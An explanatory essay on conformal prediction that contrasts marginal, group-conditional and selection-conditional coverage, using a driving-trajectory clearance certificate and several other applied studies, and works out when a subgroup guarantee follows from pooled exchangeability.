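# Marginal and conditional coverage in conformal safety guarantees, and when a subgroup needs its own exchangeability assumption

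## What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts an error bound on a predictive model's output without assuming that the model is right. The user takes a finished model, measures its errors on cases with known outcomes, and uses those errors to set a margin for the next case. Under one assumption about how the old cases relate to the new one, the margin holds with a probability the user chose in advance, such as 90%. A poor model gets a wider margin, which makes up for its larger errors. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form of the idea in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer wrote the first book on it in 2005. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) collects the modern theory with its proofs.

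Safety engineers can use this guarantee for self-driving cars, which choose their paths using forecasts of other road users' behaviour that nobody can prove correct. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, leave the forecast unchanged and bound the effect of its errors. The planner, the software that chooses the path, generates 15 candidate trajectories for the next four seconds and selects one. The software also uses the forecast to predict a margin, roughly the smallest distance between the car and anything around it, though the real clearance is known only afterwards. Chang and Ahmed took 300 recorded drives, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, compared the predicted margins with the actual ones in half of them, and derived a correction. For a new drive, the certificate is the predicted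 margin minus the correction, in metres. The real clearance should fall below the certificate with probability at most 10%.

### Units, scores and exchangeability

The *unit* is whatever the guarantee counts, such as a patient, a document or a driving session. Each unit has a *score* that measures how badly the prediction fitted the outcome, with larger scores being worse. For a model that predicts blood pressure, the score can be the absolute difference between the prediction and the measurement. In the driving case, the score is the predicted margin minus the realized one. A score of 0.5 means the software overestimated the margin by half a metre, and a negative score means the car had more room than predicted. The *calibration set* is a set of held-out units with known outcomes. The *error budget*, alpha, is the largest error probability that the guarantee allows, and *coverage* is the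 probability that the stated set or bound holds for the true outcome.

The guarantee assumes only that the calibration units and the next unit are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Barber's *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction* describes this more plainly, as every ordering being equally likely if you know the data but not their order.

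Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are drives dealt one at a time, without replacement, from a shuffled archive of 300. Each drive dealt changes what is left, so the draws depend on one another, yet every order is equally likely. Chang and Ahmed's experiment has this form, since a random split assigned 150 of the 300 sessions to calibration and the other 150 to testing. In real deployment, nobody shuffles past drives together with future ones, so whoever issues the certificate has to defend the assumption that they are exchangeable.

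For a non-example, Barber gives a stationary time series with dependence. Every reading in such a series has the same distribution, but each one resembles its neighbours, and a shuffle would destroy the resemblance. Successive planning moments within one drive are like this: a truck that is close now will still be close a moment later. Chang and Ahmed therefore assume exchangeability between sessions only. Where a session contains several planning moments, they take the worst score among them as the session's score. That permits any dependence inside the session and makes the bound hold at all of its moments at once. (In their experiment each session supplied a single planning moment, so the two scores coincide.)

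### Calibration step by step

The most common version is *split* conformal prediction, which builds the model on one set of data and calibrates it on another. It has four steps.

1. Fix the model and the scoring rule without looking at any calibration outcome.
2. Compute the scores S₁, …, Sₙ of the n calibration units.
3. Compute the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and let the threshold q be the k-th of them. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
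4. For the next unit, whose known features are x, state the set C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}, which contains every outcome y whose score s(x, y) would be no larger than q.

With the absolute difference as the score, the set in the last step is the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q. The driving case uses a one-sided bound, in which the realized margin is at least the predicted margin minus q. Chang and Ahmed built their margin so that it never exceeds the true distance between the vehicles' outlines, so a lower bound on the margin is also a lower bound on the physical clearance.

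People are most likely to go wrong at the first step. A model usually fits its training data too closely, so its errors there are smaller than its errors on new data, and training scores would make q too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a subtler leak, in which an analyst has two finished models and keeps whichever has the lower error on the calibration set. The coverage of the resulting intervals is then no longer guaranteed to be at least 1 − alpha. For a planner, Chang and Ahmed freeze the generation of candidates, the forecast, the rule for choosing among candidates and the fallback behaviour, because all of these affect which trajectory the car ends up with. The certificate then applies to the trajectory that the planner selected.

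### Why the rank is enough

Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the next unit, which nobody knows yet. The same fixed rule produces all n + 1 scores, so if the units are exchangeable, the scores are too. Suppose for simplicity that no two scores are equal and that k is at most n. Then Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1 scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest, with probability 1/(n + 1) for each rank. It is at most q exactly when its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower. Hence

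P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − alpha,

where the inequality comes from the rounding up in k. Since the rounding adds less than one to k, the coverage exceeds 1 − alpha by less than 1/(n + 1). If ties can occur, the equality becomes "at least" and the lower bound survives. The argument uses no property of the model and none of the distribution of the scores beyond exchangeability.

With 19 calibration drives and alpha = 0.10, (19 + 1) × 0.90 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score, which is the second largest. If the two largest overestimates are 0.6 m and 1.9 m (invented numbers), q is 0.6 m, and a new drive with a predicted margin of 2.0 m gets a certificate of 1.4 m. The 19 sorted scores cut the number line into 20 gaps, and the new score is equally likely to land in any of them. Eighteen of the gaps lie below 0.6 m, so the certificate holds with probability 18/20, exactly 90%. q covers 18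 of the 19 calibration drives, or 94.7%, which is more than the 90% guaranteed for the new drive because q is chosen without seeing the new drive's score.

With only 19 drives, a stricter budget quickly shrinks the certificate. At alpha = 0.05, the rank is 19, q is 1.9 m, and the certificate falls to 0.1 m. At alpha = 0.04, the rank is 20, but there are only 19 scores, so there is no finite bound.

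With 150 calibration sessions and alpha = 0.10, as in Chang and Ahmed's main experiment, the rank is 136. They calibrated two ways of computing the predicted margin. One used a single forecast of the surrounding traffic, and its q was 1.43 m. The other used Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), the average margin over the worst 10% or 30% of sampled forecasts, and its q was 0.03 m. Calibration gives both the same 90% guarantee. The smaller correction alone is weak evidence that CVaR is better, because a more pessimistic margin starts out lower. But the share of test trajectories with a certificate of zero or more also rose, from 68.7% with the single forecast to 87.3% with CVaR, so CVaR did make the certificates more useful.

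### The two averages

The probability in the guarantee runs over everything random in the procedure, and two things are random. The next unit is one. The calibration set is the other, because a different set of drives would have given a different q. Written out,

P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) = E[ P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q | calibration set) ] ≥ 1 − alpha,

where E is the average over all the calibration sets that someone might have drawn. An engineer draws only one. With the q from that set, coverage over future drives is some fixed and unknown number, which might be 86% or 94%. The theorem puts the average of such numbers at 90% or more; single draws scatter around it, more widely the smaller the calibration set.

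The guarantee also applies to only one future unit at a time. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the same q is used for m future units and all the data are independent draws, all m bounds hold together with probability at least (1 − alpha)ᵐ. They also show that with a very large calibration set, the probability is typically close to that figure. For ten drives at alpha = 0.10, the figure is about 35%, so at least one of ten valid 90% certificates will probably fail.

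### Four kinds of coverage

The average over the next unit is the one that users tend to trip over, because each of them cares about some particular part of the population. Write X for what is known about a unit at prediction time, Y for its outcome and C(X) for the stated set. Let G be the group to which the unit belongs, and let A = 1 mean that a gate accepted the unit, for example by certifying a trajectory. Four guarantees are then easy to confuse:

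- Marginal coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − alpha.
- Group-conditional coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X) | G = g) ≥ 1 − alpha for each named group g, such as each city.
- Selection-conditional coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X) | A = 1) ≥ 1 − alpha.
- Pointwise coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − alpha for almost every value x.

These kinds of coverage all average over the random draw of calibration data, but they differ in which test units they average over. The rank proof establishes only marginal coverage.

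Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference between marginal and conditional coverage with the example of a doctor. She uses each new patient's age, family history and symptoms to give a range for how much a treatment is likely to lower their blood pressure. Her ranges have 95% marginal coverage, which means they have a 95% chance of being right on average across all the patients she might see. They could still have a 0% chance of being right for patients under 25, as long as coverage for older patients is far enough above 95% to compensate.

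Marginal coverage is the average of each group's coverage, weighted by the group's share of the population, so it can be high even when one group's coverage is low. If patients under 25 are 4% of the clinic and every one of them gets a wrong range, 99% coverage among the rest still brings the total to 95%. The same can happen with a larger group and a milder failure. If drives are split evenly between three cities, coverage of 100%, 100% and 70% averages to 90%.

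So the doctor's 95% does not imply group-conditional coverage, because the ranges are always wrong for patients under 25 as a group. It does not imply pointwise coverage either, because the ranges fail at every age below 25. Nor does it imply selection-conditional coverage. If a gate passed on the doctor's statement only when the patient was under 25, every accepted statement would be wrong, even though the 95% would still hold for the clinic as a whole.

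Pointwise coverage of at least 95% would guarantee at least 95% coverage for any group defined by X, because the group's coverage is an average of the coverage at each X in it. With continuous features, though, no method can provide pointwise coverage with sets of useful size unless it assumes more about the data. Even pointwise coverage would not automatically carry over to accepted units if the gate depends on q. Chang and Ahmed's gate does, since it certifies a trajectory when the predicted margin is at least q plus a requested buffer. When a calibration draw produces a small q, the gate certifies more trajectories and coverage is lower, so the certified trajectories come disproportionately from draws with low coverage.

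Chang and Ahmed describe their guarantee as marginal, not conditional on the subset of certified trajectories. For a certified trajectory in Singapore, the 90% therefore refers to the whole population of sessions, certified or not, in all three cities.

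## Writing down the claim: accepted and unsafe, or unsafe given accepted

A *joint guarantee* bounds the probability that a drive is both certified and unsafe. A *selection-conditional guarantee* bounds the probability that a drive is unsafe given that the gate certified it. The two are easy to confuse because "at most 10% false certificates" could mean either. A passenger in a certified car wants the selection-conditional guarantee, but Chang and Ahmed prove the joint one. The gap between the two depends on how often the gate certifies a drive.

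### The margin and its error

For the driving certificate, Chang and Ahmed use a lower bound on the clearance between the car and each road user. They draw a rectangle around each and measure the gap between the two rectangles along the car's lengthwise and sideways axes. Each gap is the distance between the rectangles' centres along that axis, minus half of each rectangle's extent along it. The larger of the two gaps is the lower bound. If it is 2 m, an empty strip 2 m wide separates the rectangles, so the true distance between them is at least 2 m. If the rectangles overlap, the true clearance is negative and equals the largest gap over four axes, two from each rectangle. The car's two axes are among the four, so the larger of their gaps still can't exceed the true clearance.

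Chang and Ahmed then smooth the maximum so that it is differentiable. With g₁ and g₂ for the two gaps and κ > 0 for a smoothing constant, the margin is

h = (1/κ) log(e^(κg₁) + e^(κg₂)) − (log 2)/κ.

The sum of the two exponentials is at most twice the larger one, so h never exceeds the larger gap. It is at most (log 2)/κ below that gap. The margin of a whole trajectory is the smallest h over all road users and all 41 time steps of the four-second plan. This margin is at most the true clearance for any trajectory and any future, and proving this requires no statistics.

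The predicted margin m is this formula applied to the forecast, and the realized margin h* is the same formula applied to the recorded traffic. The score is m − h*. Chang and Ahmed call it the *post-selection residual* because they compute it for the trajectory that the planner selected.

It matters that the calibration uses the selected trajectory. Suppose the forecast errs at random on each of the 15 candidates, sometimes overestimating the available room and sometimes underestimating it. A planner that favours candidates with more room will tend to pick one whose room was overestimated, so the average error over all 15 would understate the error on the chosen one. Calibrating on chosen trajectories accounts for this, whatever rule the planner uses to choose.

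It also ties the threshold q to that rule. Chang and Ahmed compared a clearance-based selector with the built-in selector of PDM-Closed, the planner that generated the candidates. With the single-forecast margin, the two picked different trajectories in 271 of 300 sessions, so a q calibrated for one would not transfer to the other. For a certificate that holds for all 15 candidates at once, Chang and Ahmed suggest using the largest of the 15 residuals as the score. That score is never smaller than the chosen trajectory's residual, so q can only stay the same or grow.

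The residual also reflects road users that the forecast left out. The forecast covers at most 12 moving road users, while the realized margin counts every vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle in the log. If the forecast omits a cyclist who then comes close, the session gets a large score.

### The gate and its proof

The user names a buffer ρ of zero metres or more, and the gate certifies a trajectory when m ≥ q + ρ. A false certification is a certified trajectory whose true clearance d turns out to be below ρ. Suppose one occurs. Then

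h* ≤ d < ρ ≤ m − q.

The left inequality is the geometric fact above, the middle one says that the trajectory was unsafe, and the right one says that the gate certified it. Rearranging the two ends gives m − h* > q, so the score exceeded the threshold. Conformal calibration allows that with probability at most alpha, and therefore

P(certified and d < ρ) ≤ alpha.

When a session has several planning moments, a false certification at any one of them pushes the session's score above q, so alpha bounds the probability that the session contains any false certification.

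A score above q need not produce a false certification, though. Suppose q is 1.43 metres and the predicted margin m is 5 metres, which gives a certified clearance of 3.57 metres. If the true clearance is 3 metres, the certificate overstates it by 0.57 metres, but the trajectory is still safe for a user who asked for no buffer. The proof also covers a buffer chosen late, because whenever the score is at most q, the true clearance is at least m − q, and no buffer that the gate would have certified is larger than that.

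The number of trajectories the gate accepts does not appear in the proof. Chang and Ahmed call their result "a marginal joint event guarantee, not a conditional guarantee".

They also say clearly that it doesn't cover a car that keeps replanning. In a simulated test on 50 scenarios, they let the planner keep its proposal whenever the predicted margin was zero or more, and otherwise looked for an alternative that met this condition. This gate left out the correction q, and each replanning moment depended on the ones before it. They claim no conformal guarantee for that test. A guarantee would require calibrating the complete driving policy over separate sessions.

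### Dividing by the acceptance rate

The definition of conditional probability gives the passenger a bound:

P(unsafe | accepted) = P(accepted and unsafe) / P(accepted) ≤ alpha / P(accepted).

At alpha = 0.10, the CVaR gate accepts 87.3% of trajectories, so the ceiling on the unsafe rate among accepted trajectories is 0.10/0.873, or about 11.5%. The single forecast accepts 68.7%, which gives a ceiling of 14.6%. Halving alpha lowers the single forecast's ceiling only to 0.05/0.407, or 12.3%, because the correction rises from 1.43 m to 3.66 m and the acceptance rate drops to 40.7%. The CVaR gate still accepts 84% to 86% at alpha = 0.05, so its ceiling falls to about 6%.

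When a gate accepts few items, the joint bound can be useless to someone with an accepted item. If a gate accepts 10% of items and all of those are unsafe, the probability that an item is accepted and unsafe is 10%, so the gate meets a 10% joint bound. Dividing that bound by the acceptance rate gives 0.10/0.10 = 100%, which is the correct probability that an accepted item is unsafe. No general formula can give a tighter bound, because the joint bound allows this case.

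Real gates can come close to this. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, screened molecules for activity against an HIV target, using a dataset where only 3% were active. They built conformal prediction sets with 90% coverage and accepted every molecule whose set contained only "active". About 80% of the accepted molecules were inactive. Roughly nine in ten sets contained both labels and so could not be wrong, which meant that almost all the errors allowed by the coverage guarantee could fall in the small group that the gate accepted. Even at 99% coverage, more than 35% of the accepted molecules were inactive.

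A stricter acceptance rule also loosens the upper bound on the probability that a certified trajectory is unsafe. Suppose a user raises the buffer ρ from zero to 2 m and the acceptance rate falls to 25% (an invented figure). The joint bound is still 10%, so the bound for certified trajectories rises to 10%/25% = 40%. The certified trajectories may well be safer than before, but that doesn't follow from the joint bound.

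To guarantee an unsafe rate of at most 5% among certified trajectories when the acceptance rate is 84%, the user has to set the joint budget, alpha, to 0.05 × 0.84 = 4.2%. Lowering alpha raises q and reduces acceptances, so the user then has to recompute the acceptance rate and check the guarantee again. The size of the calibration set also limits the guarantee. With 150 calibration sessions, the smallest alpha that gives a finite q is 1/151, so the ceiling for certified trajectories can't go below about 0.7%, even if the gate accepts everything.

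All these ceilings leave out the uncertainty in the acceptance rate, which Chang and Ahmed estimated from 150 test sessions. For the CVaR gate at alpha = 0.10, a 95% Wilson interval (a standard interval for a proportion) puts the acceptance rate between about 81% and 92%. At the lower end, the ceiling is 12.3% instead of 11.5%. For the single forecast at alpha = 0.05, the interval is 33% to 49%, and the lower end gives a ceiling of 15%.

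The calculation has another mismatch, which more test sessions would not fix. The joint guarantee averages over calibration sets, so the denominator should too, but 87.3% is the acceptance rate for the one q that Chang and Ahmed computed. I would read 11.5% as a decent estimate of the ceiling for the procedure, but it is not a proven ceiling for that particular q.

### What the test sessions showed

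The 300 sessions come from nuPlan, a public benchmark of recorded drives. Chang and Ahmed pooled the three cities before splitting the sessions at random, so the 150 test sessions are a roughly even mix of the three. (Chang and Ahmed also calibrated each city separately, as a diagnostic and without claiming further guarantees.) The buffer was zero throughout, so "unsafe" means that the planned path of the car overlapped the recorded path of another road user. Multiplying the published rates by 150 gives these counts:

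| Margin | alpha | Clearance below certificate | Certified | Certified and unsafe | Unsafe share of certified | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 0.10 | 10 | 103 | 1 | 1.0% | 14.6% |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 0.10 | 6 | 131 | 3 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.10 | 5 | 131 | 3 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| Single forecast | 0.05 | 5 | 61 | 1 | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 0.05 | 4 | 129 | 3 | 2.3% | 5.8% |
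| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.05 | 4 | 126 | 2 | 1.6% | 6.0% |

With CVaR at alpha = 0.10, about 3 of 131 certified sessions were unsafe, far fewer than the 15 the ceiling would allow. Part of the difference comes from the proof, which counts every score above q as a false certification. With the single forecast at alpha = 0.10, the true clearance fell below the certificate in 10 sessions, but only one was a false certification. In the other nine, either the gate had rejected the trajectory or the rectangles never touched.

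Three events are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for 3 out of 131 runs from 0.8% to 6.5%, which is decent evidence that the true rate among certified sessions was below the 11.5% ceiling for this q and this mix of cities. This is an empirical estimate, which the conformal proof does not strengthen.

The single forecast had one false certification at each alpha. These must be the same session, because any trajectory certified with the larger q would also have passed with the smaller one. To pass at alpha = 0.05, the session needed a predicted margin of at least 3.66 m, but the paths overlapped, and a somewhat larger correction does little against an error of that size.

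### The same errors over different denominators

The choice of population also sets the denominator of the error rate. Chang and Ahmed kept only planning moments with at least one moving road user nearby. If they had included empty roads, the gate would probably have certified most of the additional trajectories without incident. The joint error rate would then have fallen, even though certified trajectories in traffic would have been no safer.

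*CHOIR* (Rafe and Das, 2026) uses Texas police crash records to predict a range of injury levels for each driver, on a five-level scale from no injury to death. One of its guarantees is that the joint probability of a record being fatal and its range omitting the fatal level is at most alpha. Among fatal records alone, the bound on the probability of omission is alpha / P(fatal), which is much larger than alpha when deaths are rare.

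Of their 810,082 test records, 2,475 were fatal, or 0.31%. Rafe and Das first tried budgets between 1% and 10%. All of these exceed the share of fatal records, so a method that missed every death would have met them. The calibration therefore did not constrain the ranges, which missed 1,544 deaths. That is 0.19% of all records, well within budget, but 62.4% of the deaths. A budget of 0.05% did constrain the ranges. The joint rate was 0.0495%, and the rate among deaths fell to 16.2%, close to the ceiling of about 16.4%, which is the budget divided by the unrounded share of fatal records. This conversion, which was so loose for the driving gate, is almost exact here.

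The same check applies to the driving gate. If fewer than 10% of the planner's trajectories would overlap another road user even without the gate, a gate that certifies everything meets the 10% joint bound without calibration. The joint bound on overlaps would then be uninformative, though the certificate in metres would still carry information.

Rafe and Das condition on the outcome, whereas the passenger conditions on the gate's decision, and the same errors can produce very different rates under the two. In another test, they sent a record to human review if its range reached either of the two most severe levels. With ranges from an ordered logit (a standard regression model for ranked outcomes) calibrated to 90% coverage, this rule missed 8,907 of 13,641 severe cases. Those misses were 1.10% of all records and about 1.12% of the records that skipped review, but 65.3% of the severe cases.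 Even a tight selection-conditional guarantee for the records that skipped review would not have revealed this problem. Someone who wants to know what share of dangerous cases a gate lets through needs a bound on P(accepted | unsafe), and the joint guarantee supplies only alpha / P(unsafe).

In *Passable for Whom?*, Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a street image to label a sidewalk "passable", "blocked" or "depends on you" for someone with a cane, walker, wheelchair or scooter. They had answers from 135 people about the same 50 scenes. The exchangeable unit is the person. A person's loss is the number of held-out scenes that the system wrongly called passable for them, divided by the total number of their held-out scenes. Calibration keeps the expected loss for a new person at or below alpha.

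At alpha = 5%, the system wrongly called 3.5% of all scenes passable. Of the scenes it called passable, 13.6% were ones that the person said they could not pass. It therefore called roughly a quarter of scenes passable, and an error rate of up to about 19% among them would still have met the 5% target. The error rate also varied with the mobility aid, from 11% for cane and walker users to 29% for scooter users. The scooter rate can exceed the 19% ceiling because the ceiling applies to all users pooled together. Only 22 people used scooters, so 29% is a rough estimate. Still, a scooter user who relied on the word "passable" would have been wrong far more often than the advertised 5%. Maia and colleagues state both limitations and say that the system is not for navigation safety.

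### When a false discovery rate is a joint probability

Some papers promise a bound on the *false discovery rate*, which sounds like the share of accepted items that are unsafe. Whether it is depends on how many items the gate judges together. Let R be the number of accepted items in a batch and V the number of those that are unsafe. Jin and Candès use the standard definition,

FDR = E[ V / max(1, R) ],

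where the maximum avoids division by zero when the gate accepts nothing. In a batch of one, R is either 0 or 1. If the gate rejects the item, the ratio is 0. If it accepts the item, the ratio is 1 when the item is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The average is therefore P(accepted and unsafe), which is the joint probability again.

For the gate that accepts 10% of items, all unsafe, the false discovery rate depends on the batch size. It is 10% for a batch of one. For ten independent items it is 65%, because the ratio is 1 whenever the gate accepts at least one item, which has probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰. For 50 items it is 99.5%. The gate is equally bad in all three cases, but in small batches it often accepts nothing, and each such batch counts as a zero in the average. A selection-conditional probability has no such zeros, and *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*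 (2026) leaves the risk among accepted items undefined when the acceptance probability is zero.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends both quantities from yes-or-no errors to losses of any size between 0 and 1. The *marginal deployment risk* is the expected loss from an item, counted as zero if the gate rejects it. The *selective deployment risk* is the expected average loss per accepted item in a batch, with the same maximum in the denominator. The two are equal for a single test item. As the batch grows, the selective deployment risk approaches the expected loss given acceptance, which is what the passenger wanted to know. Methods that bound the risk among accepted items more directly must account for selection, which can break the exchangeability between calibration and test items, as *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) explains.

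A joint guarantee is still the right choice for some users. Bai and Jin recommend the marginal version when there is a fixed total budget for harm, and the selective version when only low-risk items should get through. A fleet operator planning for the total number of false certifications over 1,000 sessions can use the joint bound directly. At alpha = 0.10, the expected total is at most 100, however many trajectories the gate certifies. If it certifies only 200, the bound still allows an expected 100 false certifications, or half of those certified.

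## Deciding whether a subgroup needs its own exchangeability assumption

Chang and Ahmed write that guarantees for a city or a scenario class "require the corresponding exchangeability assumption to hold for those populations". That is true, but a Singapore guarantee often needs no more assumptions than a pooled one. If the pooled assumption holds and a fixed rule assigns each session to a city, the Singapore assumption follows from it. The pooled certificate then lacks only a threshold computed from Singapore scores. The Singapore assumption is an extra one when the pooled assumption fails for the intended deployment, or when group membership depends on more than a fixed rule.

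### Why a fixed group inherits exchangeability

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be the calibration units and Zₙ₊₁ the new one, each with its features and outcome. Let g be a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns a unit to a group using only that unit's data, and let Gᵢ = g(Zᵢ) be the label of unit i. If all n + 1 units are exchangeable, then the units within each group are also exchangeable given the full list of labels. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) has the result in this form, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it for one group at a time.

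Take any list of labels g₁, …, gₙ₊₁ that has positive probability, and let I be the positions with label k. Let σ be a permutation that shuffles the positions in I and leaves all others alone. Pooled exchangeability means that the shuffled sequence has the same joint distribution as the original, so for any event A,

P( (Zᵢ) for i in I lies in A, and the labels are g₁, …, gₙ₊₁ )
= P( (Z_σ(i)) for i in I lies in A, and the shuffled labels are g₁, …, gₙ₊₁ ).

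The shuffle only moves units among positions labeled k, so the shuffled labels match the list exactly when the original labels do, and we can drop "shuffled" from the second line. Dividing both sides by the probability of the list shows that the units in I have the same conditional distribution before and after the shuffle, which is what exchangeability within the group means.

Suppose three drives are labeled Singapore, Boston, Singapore, in that order. Swapping the first and third drives leaves the list of labels unchanged, so we can't tell from the list which Singapore drive came first. Swapping the first and second changes it to Boston, Singapore, Singapore. Given the labels, a Singapore drive is therefore interchangeable with other Singapore drives but not with Boston ones.

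The pooled threshold can fail in a city because the rank argument needs the new drive to be interchangeable with every calibration drive. Once we condition on the new drive being in Singapore, only the Singapore calibration drives are interchangeable with it. If Singapore scores tend to be larger, the new score will tend to rank high in the pool. Among the Singapore scores alone, every rank is still equally likely, so a threshold computed from those scores covers a new Singapore drive with probability at least 1 − alpha. The number of Singapore calibration drives is random, but the bound holds for every list of city labels, so it also holds on average. Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, derives this group-conditional guarantee from pooled exchangeability alone.

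The missing threshold can matter a lot. With the single forecast at alpha = 0.10, Chang and Ahmed's correction was 1.43 m for the pool and 2.70 m when they calibrated on Singapore alone.

For the recorded drives, they are more cautious than necessary in not claiming a separate guarantee for each city. Their random split makes the 150 calibration and 150 test sessions exchangeable, and the city is a fixed property of a session, so thresholds computed from each city's calibration sessions would carry a guarantee for that city's test sessions. Their caution makes sense for future drives, because those were not part of a random split.

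By the inheritance result, if new Singapore drives are not exchangeable with the Singapore calibration drives, the whole pool isn't exchangeable either. Doubting the Singapore assumption therefore means doubting the pooled assumption for any deployment that includes Singapore. Pooled coverage may drop only modestly, though. If Singapore has a group share of one third, a drop of 15 percentage points in its coverage lowers pooled coverage by five points.

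### What counts as a fixed rule

The rule g can be complicated, provided it treats all units alike. Vovk lets it depend on the model's training data, so a scenario classifier trained on separate drives qualifies. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, also let a unit's group depend on the other units, as long as their order makes no difference. For example, an analyst could define "heavy traffic" as density above the median of all 151 sessions, including the new one. Using the median of only the 150 calibration sessions strictly breaks the symmetry, because the new session does not affect that median.

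An issuer can skip the group's own threshold only by assuming something about the scores. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, show that one pooled threshold works for every group if the scores have the same distribution in each group and the draws are independent. If the draws are merely exchangeable, they also require that the new unit's group carry no information about the calibration set. The corrections of 1.43 m and 2.70 m are a reason to doubt these assumptions about the errors for the single forecast. The assumptions are more plausible for the CVaR margin over the worst 10% of forecasts, where the three cities' separate corrections ranged from 0.02 m to 0.24 m.

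### The converse fails

Data can be exchangeable within every group without being exchangeable when pooled. Zeni and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten characters in running text. The stream of characters is far from exchangeable, since "u" tends to follow "q", but different instances of "a" can be almost exchangeable with one another.

Suppose a pooled threshold covers 98% of drives in Boston, 96% in Pittsburgh and 76% in Singapore (invented figures). If each city accounts for a third of drives, pooled coverage is 90%. The operator then moves cars until Singapore accounts for 60% of drives and the other two cities for 20% each. Exchangeability still holds within each city, because the drives there are the same as before, but pooled coverage falls to 84.4%.

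Exchangeability within groups is a weaker assumption than exchangeability of the pooled data. The pooled assumption implies it and also requires the group labels to be exchangeable, which rules out a change in group shares between calibration and use. Vovk remarks that conditional exchangeability would have been enough for some of his results. Dewolf and colleagues likewise say that class-by-class validity needs exchangeability within every class, although their formal theorem assumes it for the pooled data.

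An issuer who wants a guarantee for each city should usually assume only that drives are exchangeable within each city, since this weaker premise is easier to defend. It also supports a pooled guarantee. If each city's own threshold covers at least 90% of its drives, coverage is at least 90% over any mix of those cities. The weaker premise does not justify calibrating a single threshold on one mix of cities and using it on another.

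### Drives that share a label but not a source

Suppose all the Singapore calibration drives come from July, and the certificate goes into use during the December rains. Sharing the label "Singapore" does not make the two sets of drives exchangeable. Rain can change how people drive and how well the car's sensors detect them, and both affect the residual. The issuer has to assume that July and December scores are exchangeable, or collect December drives.

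Changing the fleet raises the same problem. If the new cars have sensors that miss more cyclists, their forecasts will leave out more cyclists and their residuals will tend to be larger. The change can also violate Chang and Ahmed's other assumption, that calibration and deployment use the same procedure to produce the trajectory and its margin. An exchangeability assumption for Singapore doesn't help if the software that computes the margin has changed.

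Quotas, such as Chang and Ahmed's 100 sessions per city, are less harmful. If 70% of the deployment is in Singapore, the pooled assumption is false, but the assumption for each city can still hold if that city's 100 sessions resemble its future drives. The issuer then needs to state an assumption for each city, because it can't derive them from a false pooled assumption.

Strictly speaking, quotas break pooled exchangeability even when they match the deployment. Suppose a calibration set has exactly one drive from each of three cities, and a new drive is equally likely to come from any of them. No two calibration drives share a city, but the new drive shares a city with the first calibration drive a third of the time. Swapping the new drive with a calibration drive therefore changes the joint distribution. With many drives per city and matching shares, the effect on pooled coverage is slight,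 and the quota does no harm within each city.

Scenario labels can break exchangeability in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose annotators watch the full recordings and sort the calibration sessions into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". In use, a classifier must assign the label from the sensor data available at planning time. It will put some sessions with a hidden pedestrian into the "no pedestrian" group, whose threshold was calibrated on sessions without pedestrians. If one in ten sessions in that group has a hidden pedestrian, and the bound fails in half of those sessions and in 10% of the rest, the group's error rate is 14% instead of 10%.

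The remedy is to run the classifier on the calibration sessions too, so that its labels define the subgroup in both calibration and test. The proof in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) relies on the same condition, with one fixed map applied to every calibration and test point. The map may involve random sampling if the randomness is independent across points. The classifier can therefore make mistakes, but the guarantee then applies to sessions it labels "no pedestrian", not to sessions without a pedestrian.

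### Groups that depend on the results

An analyst who chooses a group after looking at the calibration scores loses the coverage guarantee that holds for a group fixed in advance. Suppose 180 calibration drives fall into 20 equally difficult scenario classes of nine drives each. With alpha = 0.10, each class's threshold is the largest of its nine scores, which covers a new drive with probability 90% if the class was named in advance. If the analyst instead reports the class with the smallest threshold, coverage for a new drive in that class is only about 68%, assuming independent draws with no ties, because the class was selected for scores that happened to be low. Assuming exchangeability for that class would not fix this, since the selection makes its calibration scores no longer exchangeable with a new drive's score. Recalibrating the class on fresh drives does fix it, because the analyst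 chose the class before seeing the new scores.

Acceptance by a gate can have the same defect. If the gate's cutoff comes from separate data, the accepted calibration sessions are exchangeable with an accepted new one. But the cutoff of Chang and Ahmed's gate depends on q, which comes from the calibration scores.

To see what this does, suppose every drive has a predicted margin of 1 m, and the score exceeds 1 m in 20% of drives, so that the realized margin is negative. With 19 calibration drives and alpha = 0.10, q is the 18th smallest score. With no buffer, the gate certifies everything if at least 18 of the 19 scores are at most 1 m, and otherwise certifies nothing. For independent drives, it opens for about 8.3% of calibration sets. Whenever it does, at most one of the 19 accepted calibration drives has a negative margin, or 5.3%, but a new accepted drive still has a 20% chance of one.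 The accepted calibration drives look safer than the accepted new drive because they are the reason the gate opened. (The joint guarantee is intact, since 8.3% × 20% is only 1.7%.)

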